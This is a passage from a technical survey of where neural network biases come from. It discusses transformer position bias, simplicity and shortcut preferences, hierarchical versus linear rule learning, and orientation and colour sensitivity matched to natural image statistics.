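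This theory predicts a bias towards the beginning only, but language models also use the end of an input well. Wu and colleagues left the difference as an open problem. Chowdhury's answer is the residual connection, which carries each position's previous value past the attention step. If α is the share of each layer's result that comes from attention, the influences over H layers are the entries in the last row of

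N^H,  with N = (1 − α)I + αM

The matrix M does the averaging, and I, the identity matrix, leaves every position unchanged. With equal mixing, α = 1/2, the first layer gives

x₁,  (x₁ + 3x₂)/4,  (x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃)/6

In the second layer, the last position keeps half of its own value and takes the other half from the average of all three. The result is

(23x₁ + 17x₂ + 32x₃)/72

The last token now has the most influence and the middle token the least, which is a small U-shape. No data went into the calculation, and neither did any signal that marks positions. But the U-shape depends on depth and on the mixing, as the same calculation shows for ten layers:

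| Layers | Attention's share α | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 50% | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 19% | 50% |

With equal mixing, the advantage of the last token disappears by the tenth layer. It survives only if attention contributes a small share in each layer. Residual connections alone therefore do not guarantee a U-shape in a deep network.

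The shape is also lopsided. In this model, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-last, then jumps at the last. The lowest point is the middle token in a three-token input, but it is almost at the end of a long one.

Chowdhury describes the middle of the input as a dead zone where influence shrinks like 1/(H − 1)!, or about 4 × 10⁻²³ for H = 24 layers. That seems too strong for a network with residual connections, because the factor applies only to paths that go through attention in every layer. Other paths go through attention once and use the residual connection in every other layer. In Chowdhury's formula for long inputs, these paths contribute Hα(1 − α)^(H−1) at every position, relative to an even spread. With 24 layers and α = 0.1, for example, they alone give positions in the middle about 21% of the influence they would have under an even spread.

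### Untrained and pretrained Qwen2

Chowdhury then measured the influence of each input token in Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers and about 500 million weights. Influence was measured as a gradient, which is how much a tiny change in the token's vector would change the output at the last position. With random weights and an input of 2,048 tokens, influence was high at the start of the input, low in between and high again at the very end. The rank correlation between this profile and the one the theory predicted was 0.99.

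Removing rotary position embedding (RoPE) from the untrained model left the position bias profile almost unchanged, again with a rank correlation of 0.99. This makes sense because RoPE marks positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares, and rotating a random vector gives an equally random one. Many researchers had attributed part of the position bias to RoPE, and it may still matter after training, when the vectors are no longer random. Untrained GPT-2 models, which mark positions in a different way, had a similar profile.

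The pretrained Qwen2 still showed the U-shape when influence was averaged over 200 texts from a question-answering dataset. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times the lowest afterwards. So the architecture can account for the valley that exists before training, but most of the valley's depth in the pretrained model, measured by this ratio, developed during training.

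Some of the changes were clearly learned. The peak at the end spread over the last 10–15% of the tokens. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, influence spiked at the joins in the pretrained model but not in the untrained one.

It is harder to tell why the valley deepened. Chowdhury suggests that the architecture also slows learning in the middle, because positions with little influence receive small gradients. In a short training run from random weights, the valley became relatively deeper within 100 steps. But the run used only 50 documents, and natural text may itself reward attention to the beginning and the end. Training the same network on data whose answers lie mostly in the middle would help separate these explanations, but Chowdhury leaves that to future work.

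Herasimchyk and colleagues studied only pretrained models. They measured how much attention contributes in each layer and calculated the influence profile from that, without using the measured influence. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between the calculated and measured profiles was 0.09, so turning one into the other would require moving the influence by an average of 9% of the input's length. The distance was 0.62 without residual connections and 0.60 with equal mixing. The poor result for equal mixing is expected from the ten-layer example.

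They also rescaled the attention part of six models and correctly predicted the direction of the change at both ends in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections shapes the profile, but weaker evidence that the profile is independent of data, since training helped set that balance. Chowdhury makes this objection to an earlier version of their work, calling its claim of an architectural prior partly circular.

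Herasimchyk and colleagues have their own reservation about Chowdhury's theory, which uses the same uniform averaging and the same mixing share in every layer. It predicts a falling curve with a single spike at the end, but the pretrained models they measured have broader U-shapes. They also prove that the total amount of attention mixing over the layers determines whether all influence ends up at the first token. Later tokens keep some influence if this total stays finite as layers are added, but lose it all if the total grows without limit. Any constant mixing share above zero therefore leads to collapse onto the first token in a deep enough network.

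None of this directly explains the loss of retrieval accuracy. A large gradient means that a token affects the output, but it doesn't necessarily make the answer correct. An untrained language model has a U-shaped influence profile, yet its retrieval accuracy is at chance wherever the information is in the input. Both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. say that they have not established the link to retrieval.

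Wu and colleagues measured accuracy in small trained networks and found a dip in the middle only when the training data favoured both ends. Those networks had only attention layers followed by a classifier, which leaves open whether a full transformer trained on neutral data would show the dip. The profile of the untrained network still makes it plausible that architecture contributes to the retrieval problem.

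### What training can remove or add

Training can erase a preference present at the start, but the effects of the starting weights can also persist. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a small convolutional network on photographs in ten categories and varied the scale of its random starting weights. With the basic optimiser SGD, small steps and batches of 128 images, the network learned more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but its accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left this difference essentially unchanged.

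Other training methods removed most or all of the starting weights' influence. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. With a standard SGD recipe, including larger steps, data augmentation and a penalty on large weights, it fell to zero. Whether a trained model still reflects its starting weights therefore depends on the whole training procedure, and a perfect fit to the training data doesn't show that their influence is gone.

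Das and colleagues varied the starting weights and kept the architecture fixed. Forgetting in their sense therefore does not remove the architecture's influence, because the same weights still map to the same functions. A simplicity bias that comes from ReLU can survive this forgetting, whereas one that comes from small starting weights in a tanh network may not.

A preference missing from random networks may still arise from the way an architecture learns. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD picks more or less evenly among the weights that fit the training data. If so, trying random weights until some fit should generalise about as well as SGD. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found that random sampling did worse than SGD in tests with at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues estimated the results of random sampling with much larger training sets and found that it often did as well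 as SGD or better.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested sizes in between. It used three small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Even the smallest network had 75,958 weights, far too many to try every weight setting, so the paper used a sampling method from statistical physics. The method is designed to find rare combinations of training and test accuracy, and it estimates how many weight settings produce each combination.

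The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. When examples were few, gradient descent added a useful bias that randomly drawn weights that fit the training data lacked, but the architecture accounted for more of the result as the number of examples increased. The networks and training sets were tiny by current standards, so applying the figures to a language model would be risky.

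Comparing only the complexity of untrained networks could wrongly suggest that width makes no difference. In *Neural Redshift*, wider random networks were no simpler or more complex than narrow ones. But as *Deep lifts* (2026) notes, Peleg and Hein found settings in which widening a network improved generalisation when it was trained with SGD, but not when its weights were chosen at random from those that fit the data.

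## Training on data that fit two rules equally well

Some preferences, such as one for shape over colour when naming objects, appear only after training. To detect them, researchers train a network on a training set that two or more rules fit equally well, then test it on items where the rules give different answers. Suppose every training picture labelled "yes" shows a red square and every picture labelled "no" shows a blue circle. A network can learn this task from colour or from shape. If it then labels a red circle "yes", it has used colour, although the labels gave it no reason to prefer colour to shape. The same method works for an agent's goals, since its rewards can also fit two different aims.

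The test reveals a bias that did not come from the labels in this training set. The bias could come from the architecture, the optimiser, earlier training, or the way the pictures present the two cues, and the test does not show which.

### Colour, shape, scale and orientation

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran this test with four cues at once. They used small images of simple shapes on a black background. The cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation, each with three values numbered 1 to 3. In the training set, the numbers always matched the label, so an image with label 2 had colour 2, shape 2, scale 2 and orientation 2. A network could reach 100% accuracy on this set by using any one of the cues.

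The test images covered all 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A network's score for a cue is the share of test images on which its answer matches that cue's number, with every combination counted equally. A network that always follows colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because colour and shape have the same number in 27 of the 81 combinations. The expected score for a cue that a network ignores is therefore 33.3%.

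Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, ten times each. All three scored near 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored 33.3% for everything else, while the ResNet made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant cue.

Their explanation is that functions based on simple cues take up more of the space of possible weights, much as simple functions do among random networks. They estimated how simple each cue is by looking for the smallest version of the ResNet that could memorise that cue's labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest size they tried.

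They also started the ResNet from weights that already followed one cue, shifted those weights by a random amount, and trained it on the ambiguous images. Networks that began with colour kept using it even after large shifts, while those that began with shape, scale or orientation gradually switched to colour as the shifts grew. This supports the idea that colour solutions are more common, at least near the solutions they tested.

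The evidence doesn't establish that the architecture imposes the preference for colour. A preference imposed by the architecture has to change when the architecture does, and this one hardly changed across three very different designs. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the ordering depends on the nature of the cues rather than on the architecture. The cause could also be something all three networks share, such as training by gradient descent.

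### The randomised-feature test

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, wanted a definition of "simple" that did not depend on a network. In their main dataset, each example is a list of 50 numbers and belongs to one of two categories. The first number is positive in one category and negative in the other, so a single cut-off separates them. Each of the other 49 numbers falls into one of five bands that alternate between the categories, so separating them takes four cut-offs. Any one of the 50 numbers predicts the category perfectly. Before training, Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random, so each number the network received was a mixture of the original 50.

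To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. The new value is still ordinary, so the input does not look unfamiliar, but the value is no longer related to the category.

Randomising the simple feature lowered the networks' score for ranking the two categories from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.5 (chance), so the networks relied on that feature, though they might also have used the others. Randomising all 49 complex features at once left the score at 1.0 and barely changed the networks' outputs, so the networks did not rely on the complex features at all. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones.

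The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones.

A version with pictures gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

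The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the category for only 95% of examples, while each complex feature (now with seven bands) still predicted it perfectly. Small fully connected networks still followed the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples, although they could have scored 100% by using a complex one.

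Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. The data had one simple feature, one three-band feature and many features of pure noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the simple feature were at least roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band feature, where d is the number of inputs. The result holds even if the simple feature separates the categories by a much smaller gap than the three-band feature does, so larger or more widely separated values can't explain the preference for the simple feature.

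### Equally predictive does not mean equally easy to extract

The image experiments are more open to that kind of explanation. One pixel inside an object is enough to identify its colour, but its shape or orientation depends on the arrangement of many pixels. A preference for colour may therefore reflect how the images encode the cues as much as any general property of the networks.

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, tried to make two cues equally visible by drawing each with 27 pixels. One cue was a scatter of dots, either spread evenly or gathered in the centre or a corner. The other was a set of three symbols, each a plus sign or a cross, whose combination gave the category. A network trained on both cues correctly classified 96% of new images that contained only the dots and 33%, which is chance, of those that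 contained only the symbols.

The two cues had the same number of pixels, but they were not equally easy to learn. Networks trained on one cue alone needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the dots and 849 to learn the symbols.

Changing the training data changed which cue the network relied on more. When the dots indicated the wrong category in 23% of the training images, a network with 100 hidden units reached 85% accuracy on the symbols alone and 77% on the dots alone. Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on an unreliable simple feature, but that feature was right 95% of the time, and the cues were of a different kind. The amount of evidence needed to overcome a preference probably has to be measured case by case.

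*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). When two features were equally predictive, models relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive.

The same experiments offer some evidence about architecture. With the training data and starting weights fixed, networks with nonlinear activation functions relied more on the available feature than purely linear ones did. Deeper networks also relied on it more than shallower ones. So the encoding of the cues makes a bias possible, and the design of the network affects how strong the bias is.

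Availability is hard to define, though. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing ideas of what makes a feature simple, including low frequency, a short description, and being easy for a linear classifier to read from an untrained network. Defining an easy cue as one that networks learn quickly makes the finding that they prefer easy cues close to circular. Shah and colleagues' count of cut-offs avoids this circularity because it can be computed without a network, but it is difficult to apply to photographs.

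Measured availability can also depend on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a misleading label became more available to a model as its correlation with the true label increased. An experimenter who changes one may therefore unintentionally change the other.

A partial remedy is to train the network on each cue alone and report how long training takes and how well the network performs. If colour takes far less training than shape, this suggests that this network is biased towards colour in these images. Redrawing the images with fainter colours or larger shapes while keeping the network the same would show how much of the bias depends on the encoding.

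### Word order or sentence structure

Language data can be used to compare two rules that use the same words, so neither depends on a more visible part of the input than the other. One rule may still be easier to compute.

Moving "does" to the front turns "My walrus does move" into a question. This fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle." The hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

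McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on questions that fit both rules. The training set also contained sentences like the one about the zebras, but only for the networks to copy, never to turn into questions. They then tested whether the networks' questions from such sentences began with the auxiliary of the main clause.

They compared three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Some also had attention, which gave the network access to earlier words while it produced the question. Location-based attention selects words by position, and content-based attention also uses their content. The table gives the median share, over 100 training runs, of questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary.

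| | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The architecture clearly matters here, since the data were the same throughout. But it is hard to say which component favours hierarchical structure, because content-based attention produced more hierarchical answers than location-based attention in the simple network and far fewer in the GRU. Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs comes from a function that keeps a GRU's internal values between −1 and 1. Adding such a limit to the LSTM with location-based attention raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing it from the GRU lowered the score from 78% to 54%.

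Results also depended heavily on the random seed. Simple networks with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90%, so a single training run could have supported either conclusion.

To test whether any of these networks had a general bias towards hierarchy, McCoy and colleagues used a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the present-tense verb should agree with its subject, "zebra", but a linear rule would make it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". Every recurrent network that learned this task almost always followed the linear rule, including the GRU that had scored 78% on questions. The GRU's success with questions must therefore have come from something more specific than a general bias towards hierarchy.

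Only one design followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It combined words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, according to each sentence's correct grammatical tree. With trees that ignored the grammar, it scored 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU given the correct grammar as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%. The bias therefore needed both the tree-shaped design and the correct trees. Those trees are information about the sentences that the other networks did not have.

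None of these biases was a hard limit. When McCoy and colleagues added examples that fit only one rule, both the tree-based network and an ordinary GRU learned to choose the right first word every time, whichever rule the examples fit.

### Transformers trained from scratch

Results for transformers have varied more. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* reported a strong bias toward linear rules, whereas Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers trained to predict every word mostly learned the hierarchical rule. They also cite a 2023 study by Murty and colleagues in which transformers switched to the hierarchical rule long after fitting the training data perfectly. So both the objective and the length of training can affect which rule a transformer learns, even when the examples stay the same.

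Ahuja and colleagues removed attention heads from their trained networks and found one part of a network that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule, even when the whole network behaved mostly according to one of them. When they added training examples that ruled out the linear rule, this coexistence disappeared. A network trained on ambiguous data may therefore learn both rules, and its answers show which one has more influence.

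They also proposed a reason for the preference. For a grammar G and training data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) · P(D | G)

The first factor is higher for a simpler grammar, and the second is higher for a grammar that fits the data more closely. On a verb agreement task, transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when a hierarchical grammar had the higher total, but failed to generalise hierarchically on one dataset where a linear grammar had the higher total. This is a correlation across a few artificial datasets. If it holds more widely, transformers have no fixed preference for hierarchy, and which rule they learn depends on which is the simplest good account of the training set.

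DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, changed the architecture instead. They replaced one attention layer of a small transformer with a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. A stack suits nested phrases because it can set an unfinished phrase aside and return to it. Their most successful version could keep track of several possible analyses of a sentence at once. They trained each network five times and averaged the probability that it gave to each answer:

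| | Plain transformer | With stack |
|---|---|---|
| Question, hierarchical first word | 64.5% | 73.2% |
| Whole question, hierarchical | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| Whole question, linear | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Tense, hierarchical | 14.5% | 47.6% |
| Tense, linear | 85.4% | 52.3% |

The stack shifted the network towards the hierarchical rule on both tasks, which is good evidence that architecture can contribute to this bias. The network still leaned slightly towards the linear rule for tense, so its preference for hierarchy was not consistent. The result can also depend on the measure used, since the plain transformer preferred the hierarchical rule when judged by the first word of the question but the linear rule when judged by the whole question.

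### Rules that the experimenters did not consider

All these tests depend on the experimenters knowing which rules the training data allow. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well. The networks used ethnicity most, but the three cues together did not account for their perfect accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

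Wilson and Frank give a clearer example, using a training set of four nine-letter strings, such as aaaabaaaa, each with its middle letter as the correct output. Kharitonov and Chaabouni had used the same strings in 2021 to compare a linear rule (give the fifth letter) with a hierarchical one (work inwards through the matching pairs to the centre), and had concluded that transformers preferred the hierarchical rule. But a third rule, giving the rarer letter, also fits the training data. In every string of the earlier test that had two different letters, the rarer letter was also the middle one, so the test could not distinguish this counting rule from the hierarchical one.

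Wilson and Frank added strings such as abaaa, for which the hierarchical rule gives the middle letter, a, and the counting rule gives the rarer letter, b. On this wider test, most of the 100 transformers followed the counting rule every time and none followed the hierarchical rule every time. Their apparent preference for hierarchy had therefore been a preference for counting. Among convolutional networks, 84 of 100 consistently gave the fifth letter.

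Transformers still preferred counting when the training set was made more like language. With 40 strings of different lengths, all 100 transformers counted. When short strings were more common than long ones, as they would be if a recursive grammar had generated them, convolutional networks and LSTMs moved towards the hierarchical rule, but 95 of the 100 transformers still counted. The mix of examples can therefore affect which rule some architectures learn while having little effect on others.

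A training set may also be less ambiguous than it looks. DuSell and Cotterell left a German task out of their main results for this reason. The task was to turn active sentences into passive ones, and the linear rule was to move the second noun. That noun always had the grammatical form of a direct object in training but a different form in the test sentences. A network could therefore avoid the linear answer by relying on the noun's form alone, which would make its score for hierarchy too high.

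McCoy and colleagues found a similar leak when they trained a GRU on questions and tense together. Its hierarchical score on the tense task rose from 4% to 99% once both tasks used the same auxiliary verbs. They suspect that the gain came from sentences the network copied in the question task, rather than from learning anything general about structure. Some of those sentences included verbs that agreed with a distant subject, which is direct evidence for the hierarchical rule that the tense task was supposed to leave open.

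### Pretraining can supply the bias

The networks discussed so far started from random weights. A pretrained language model may have learned to prefer one of the two rules from its pretraining text, before it sees the first ambiguous example.

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, pretrained transformers on different kinds of English and then fine-tuned them all on the same ambiguous examples of the question task. One pretraining corpus held 5 million words of speech addressed to children, and another held about 10 million words of Wikipedia in a similar number of sentences. The table shows how often each model chose the main clause's auxiliary, and it counts encoder and decoder layers separately.

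| Layers in each half | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

The pretraining text made a difference at every model depth. Other kinds of text could also produce the bias, but only with far more words. To get above 50%, an eight-layer model needed 100 million words of web text or Simple Wikipedia, which uses easier English, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Mixing the child-directed speech into 100 million words of web text or Wikipedia did not help.

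The exact figures may be unreliable. Mueller and Linzen chose the pretraining length that worked best for child-directed speech on these same tasks, then used it for the Wikipedia models in the table. They also pretrained each model only once. The score with 100 million words of Wikipedia was 27%, lower than with 10 million, which could be a real effect or an accident of one run. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies in which models trained on child-directed speech did not acquire the hierarchical rule. The evidence that the pretraining corpus affects which rule a model learns seems secure, but the evidence that simple speech is the best corpus for learning the hierarchical rule is weaker.

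Deeper models also acquired a stronger hierarchical preference from the same corpus, and their extra weights don't fully explain the difference. Widening the eight-layer model from 75 million to 268 million weights lowered its score after training on child-directed speech from 73% to 57%. In a separate set of published models, all pretrained on 34 billion words of web text, adding weights through extra layers improved accuracy much more than adding them through wider layers. Architecture and data therefore both contributed to the bias.

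If a pretrained model picks the hierarchical rule after training on ambiguous questions, it may have learned that preference from its pretraining corpus, so the result doesn't by itself show that the architecture imposed it.

Mueller and Linzen's corpora differed in vocabulary, sentence length and subject as well as grammar, so their results don't show which feature of the text was responsible. Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the relevant evidence more directly. They trained small GPT-2 models in two stages of 50 million tokens each. The first stage either included or left out sentences that settle how verbs agree with their subjects, such as those with another noun between subject and verb. The second stage always used English text without such sentences. During this stage, they froze the transformer's layers so that only the rest of the model could change.

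When both stages were in English, including the evidence in the first stage raised accuracy on a test of English verb agreement from 56.0% to 61.5% (chance is 50%). The gain was 1.7 percentage points when the first stage was in German, 1.0 in Russian and 0.5 in Japanese. On a smaller test made from natural sentences, only the English effect was clear. Because the architecture and the second stage were the same in each comparison, the small English gain was inherited from the first-stage data.

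The gain also depended on shared vocabulary. When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced every English token with a new one in the second stage but kept the grammar the same, the gain fell to 0.8 points. Keeping 1,000 tokens in common brought it back up to 5.8. A pretrained model can thus have a learned preference for hierarchy that hardly shows when an ambiguous test uses unfamiliar tokens, so a weak result on such a test does not rule out an effect of the pretraining data.

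## Matching the preference to the statistics of natural scenes

If a model learned a preference from its training data, the data should contain a matching pattern. For models trained on photographs, researchers compare the preference with natural scene statistics, which are measurable regularities in ordinary images, such as how often each edge orientation or colour occurs. A match makes the data a plausible source, but the network's design can produce the same preference. To test whether the data are responsible, researchers can change one statistic across the whole training set, for example by rotating every photograph, then retrain the model and check whether the preference changes accordingly.

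### Horizontal and vertical edges

Ordinary scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* reports this for both natural and human-made surroundings, and *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* notes the same pattern in infants' own views from as early as three weeks of age. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, measured edge orientations in ImageNet by passing about 1.3 million photographs through filters that each respond to edges near one of 36 angles, spaced 5° apart. They used each filter's average response strength to measure how common its angle is.

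People notice small changes of angle most easily in lines nearly horizontal or vertical. Many animals do too, including cats, goldfish and octopuses, and *A flexible Python-based touchscreen chamber for operant conditioning reveals improved visual perception* reports the same for mice. Psychologists call this the oblique effect because performance is worst for oblique lines. When people can't see a line clearly, their guesses about its angle also lean towards horizontal or vertical, so their default preference is for the angles they are most sensitive to.

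The usual explanation is efficient coding. A sensory system has limited capacity, so it does best to devote more of that capacity to whatever it meets most often. A common mathematical form of the idea is

p(θ) ∝ √J(θ)

where p(θ) is how often the angle θ occurs and J(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the system's responses identify that angle. The smallest change that the system can detect is proportional to 1/√J. If vertical edges are twice as common as diagonal ones, the theory predicts four times as much Fisher information for vertical edges, and therefore a detectable change half as large.

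### Why a match is only a correlation

The oblique effect fits the statistics of natural scenes, but animals may have it for other reasons. Henderson and Serences point out that the systems for balance and eye movement have a special relation to the horizontal axis. Animals raised in complete darkness can develop an even larger excess of brain cells tuned to horizontal and vertical edges, and animals raised seeing only diagonal lines keep some of this tuning. Evolution may also have adapted the visual system to natural scenes before the animal sees anything.

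A network's preference for horizontal and vertical edges could also come from the format of its images or from its architecture. Pixel grids, the borders of photographs and the square blocks in which many networks process images all run horizontally and vertically, as do the most common edges in photographs. A network whose design favoured these orientations would therefore match natural scenes even if it had learned nothing from them.

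Klimmasch, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions*, ran into this problem with a simulated pair of eyes. The model learned filters from natural images, and an unusually large number were tuned to horizontal or vertical edges. When they blurred away the horizontal edges in the input, the excess of horizontal filters disappeared, but they still could not exclude the pixel grid as a cause of the original excess. A model may need to see horizontal edges to develop filters for them, even if its grid favours those filters, so removing the edges would remove the excess whether the images or the grid caused it. Rotating the images is more informative, because the common edges then lie at angles that the grid does not favour.

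### Measuring sensitivity inside a network

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, ran the rotation test on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They first measured how sensitive each layer is to a small change of angle. If a layer has N units with activations y₁ to y_N, its sensitivity is

D(θ) = Σ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)²

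with the sum running over all N units. Suppose a layer has two units, and turning an edge by one degree raises the activation of one by 3 and lowers that of the other by 4. The sensitivity at that angle is 9 + 16 = 25. If the units had random noise of a fixed size, D would equal the Fisher information, so this measure is comparable to the one inferred from human performance.

Benjamin and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, and a vision transformer on Gabor patterns, which are soft-edged patches of parallel stripes. They varied the angle of the stripes and averaged over ten stripe positions so that the result would not depend on where the stripes fell. All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, and the difference in sensitivity between these angles and others was larger in deeper layers.

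Benjamin and colleagues then ran two controls that need no new training. With random starting weights, none of the three architectures showed the pattern. But trained weights also differ from random ones in size, which alone might explain the difference, so they shuffled the trained weights within each weight array. This keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement, and it removed the pattern too. The preference therefore depends on how training arranges the weights, but it may not depend on which images the network saw. An architecture could push training towards horizontal and vertical filters whatever the photographs contained.

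### Rotating every photograph

Rotating all the training photographs by 45° makes diagonal edges the most common without changing the objects, labels or architecture. When Benjamin and colleagues retrained networks on such images, the networks lost sensitivity near horizontal and vertical and gained it near the diagonals. The preference shifted with the training data, so it is data-inherited by the definition used here.

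The preference turned by 45°, but the retrained networks also kept some extra sensitivity at horizontal and vertical, where edges were now less common. Benjamin and colleagues traced an effect of this kind to pooling, which replaces a small square of neighbouring values with a single value. In some networks, such as AlexNet, these squares overlap. If a square is three positions wide and moves two positions at a time, every second row and column falls into two squares and counts twice. This overlap builds a rectangular grid into the network, which produced a significant sensitivity to horizontal and vertical.

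The three networks showed no preference with random weights, so someone who ran only that control might have wrongly concluded that the architecture contributed nothing. Henderson and Serences did find a weak preference in the deepest layers of untrained VGG-16 networks, but at the deepest layer the same measure was more than five times as large in a trained network.

Henderson and Serences also retrained VGG-16 on upright photographs and on photographs rotated by 22.5° or 45°. They trained four networks on each set, whereas Benjamin and colleagues show one network per condition. Rotating a photograph also tilts its borders, which can add edges at the angle being tested. To avoid this confound, Henderson and Serences faded every picture into a grey background outside a central circle. In all three groups, the networks discriminated best near the orientations most common in their training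 images. VGG-16 pools over squares that do not overlap, which may be one reason its preference followed the data so closely.

The fit with efficient coding was imperfect. The theory predicts a single peak in Fisher information at the most common angle, but in the deeper layers of a standard VGG-16, Fisher information was highest about 5° to either side of horizontal and vertical, with a dip at the exact angles. Many units in those layers respond most strongly to exactly horizontal or vertical edges. A unit's response hardly changes with small changes of angle around its peak, so the unit is most informative slightly to one side.

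### Splitting the preference into two shares

Because both sources contributed in Benjamin and colleagues' networks, one would like to know how much came from each. A simple calculation can estimate this if the two contributions have the same shape and add up. Let θ be the angle from horizontal. The function cos 4θ equals 1 at horizontal and vertical and −1 at the two diagonals, so it is a rough description of both contributions. Write a for the architecture's share and d for the data's share. For a network trained on upright photographs,

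S(θ) = S₀[1 + (a + d) cos 4θ]

where S is sensitivity and S₀ its average. Rotating the photographs by 45° turns the data's cos 4θ into −cos 4θ. The architecture has not moved, so a keeps its sign:

S(θ) = S₀[1 + (a − d) cos 4θ]

Now define the contrast C as the sensitivity at horizontal minus the sensitivity at the diagonal, divided by their sum. For the first network C = a + d, and for the second C = a − d. Suppose the measured contrasts are 0.30 and −0.10. These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any experiment. Then

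a = (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10

d = (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20

In this example, the data account for two-thirds of the original preference and the architecture for one-third.

The result depends on the additive assumption and on rotated photographs producing as strong a preference in the network as upright ones. If a network represents diagonal edges less easily, it may learn less from a set in which they are common. The calculation will then count the difference as part of the architecture's share, although it comes from an interaction between architecture and data.

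A third rotation can test the assumption that the two contributions simply add. After a rotation of 22.5°, the data's contribution becomes d sin 4θ, while the architecture's remains a cos 4θ. With the invented values, sensitivity should peak about 16° from horizontal, because the architecture's contribution shifts the peak back from 22.5°. A clearly different peak would mean that the assumption is wrong.

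Many training recipes flip half the photographs at random, which would ruin this check. Flipping turns an edge at 22.5° into one at −22.5°, so the two sine terms cancel. Henderson and Serences left out random flips, so their 22.5° networks could in principle provide the missing measurement. Benjamin and colleagues kept the flips, which did no harm at 45° because flipping swaps the two diagonals.

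### Shifting every hue

Hue offers a cleaner test, since a rectangular grid doesn't bias a network towards any colour. Benjamin and colleagues showed networks uniformly coloured images and measured how much each layer's response changed as the hue changed. They also counted the hues of strongly coloured pixels in the ImageNet training set. In a trained ResNet18, sensitivity was higher for the more common hues and peaked at roughly the same hues as human sensitivity.

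They then shifted every pixel's hue by 90° around the colour circle and trained a new ResNet18 on the altered photographs. Its pattern of sensitivity shifted correspondingly. A 90° shift was a good choice because images store colour as amounts of red, green and blue, which lie 120° apart on the circle. A preference caused by this format might look much the same after a 120° shift, but it would not move with the hues in a 90° shift.

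The experiment supports the view that, in that architecture, the preference is inherited from the data. Benjamin and colleagues report a shift but not how much each factor contributed to it, so the colour format may still have made a small contribution.

### Why common features become sensitive ones
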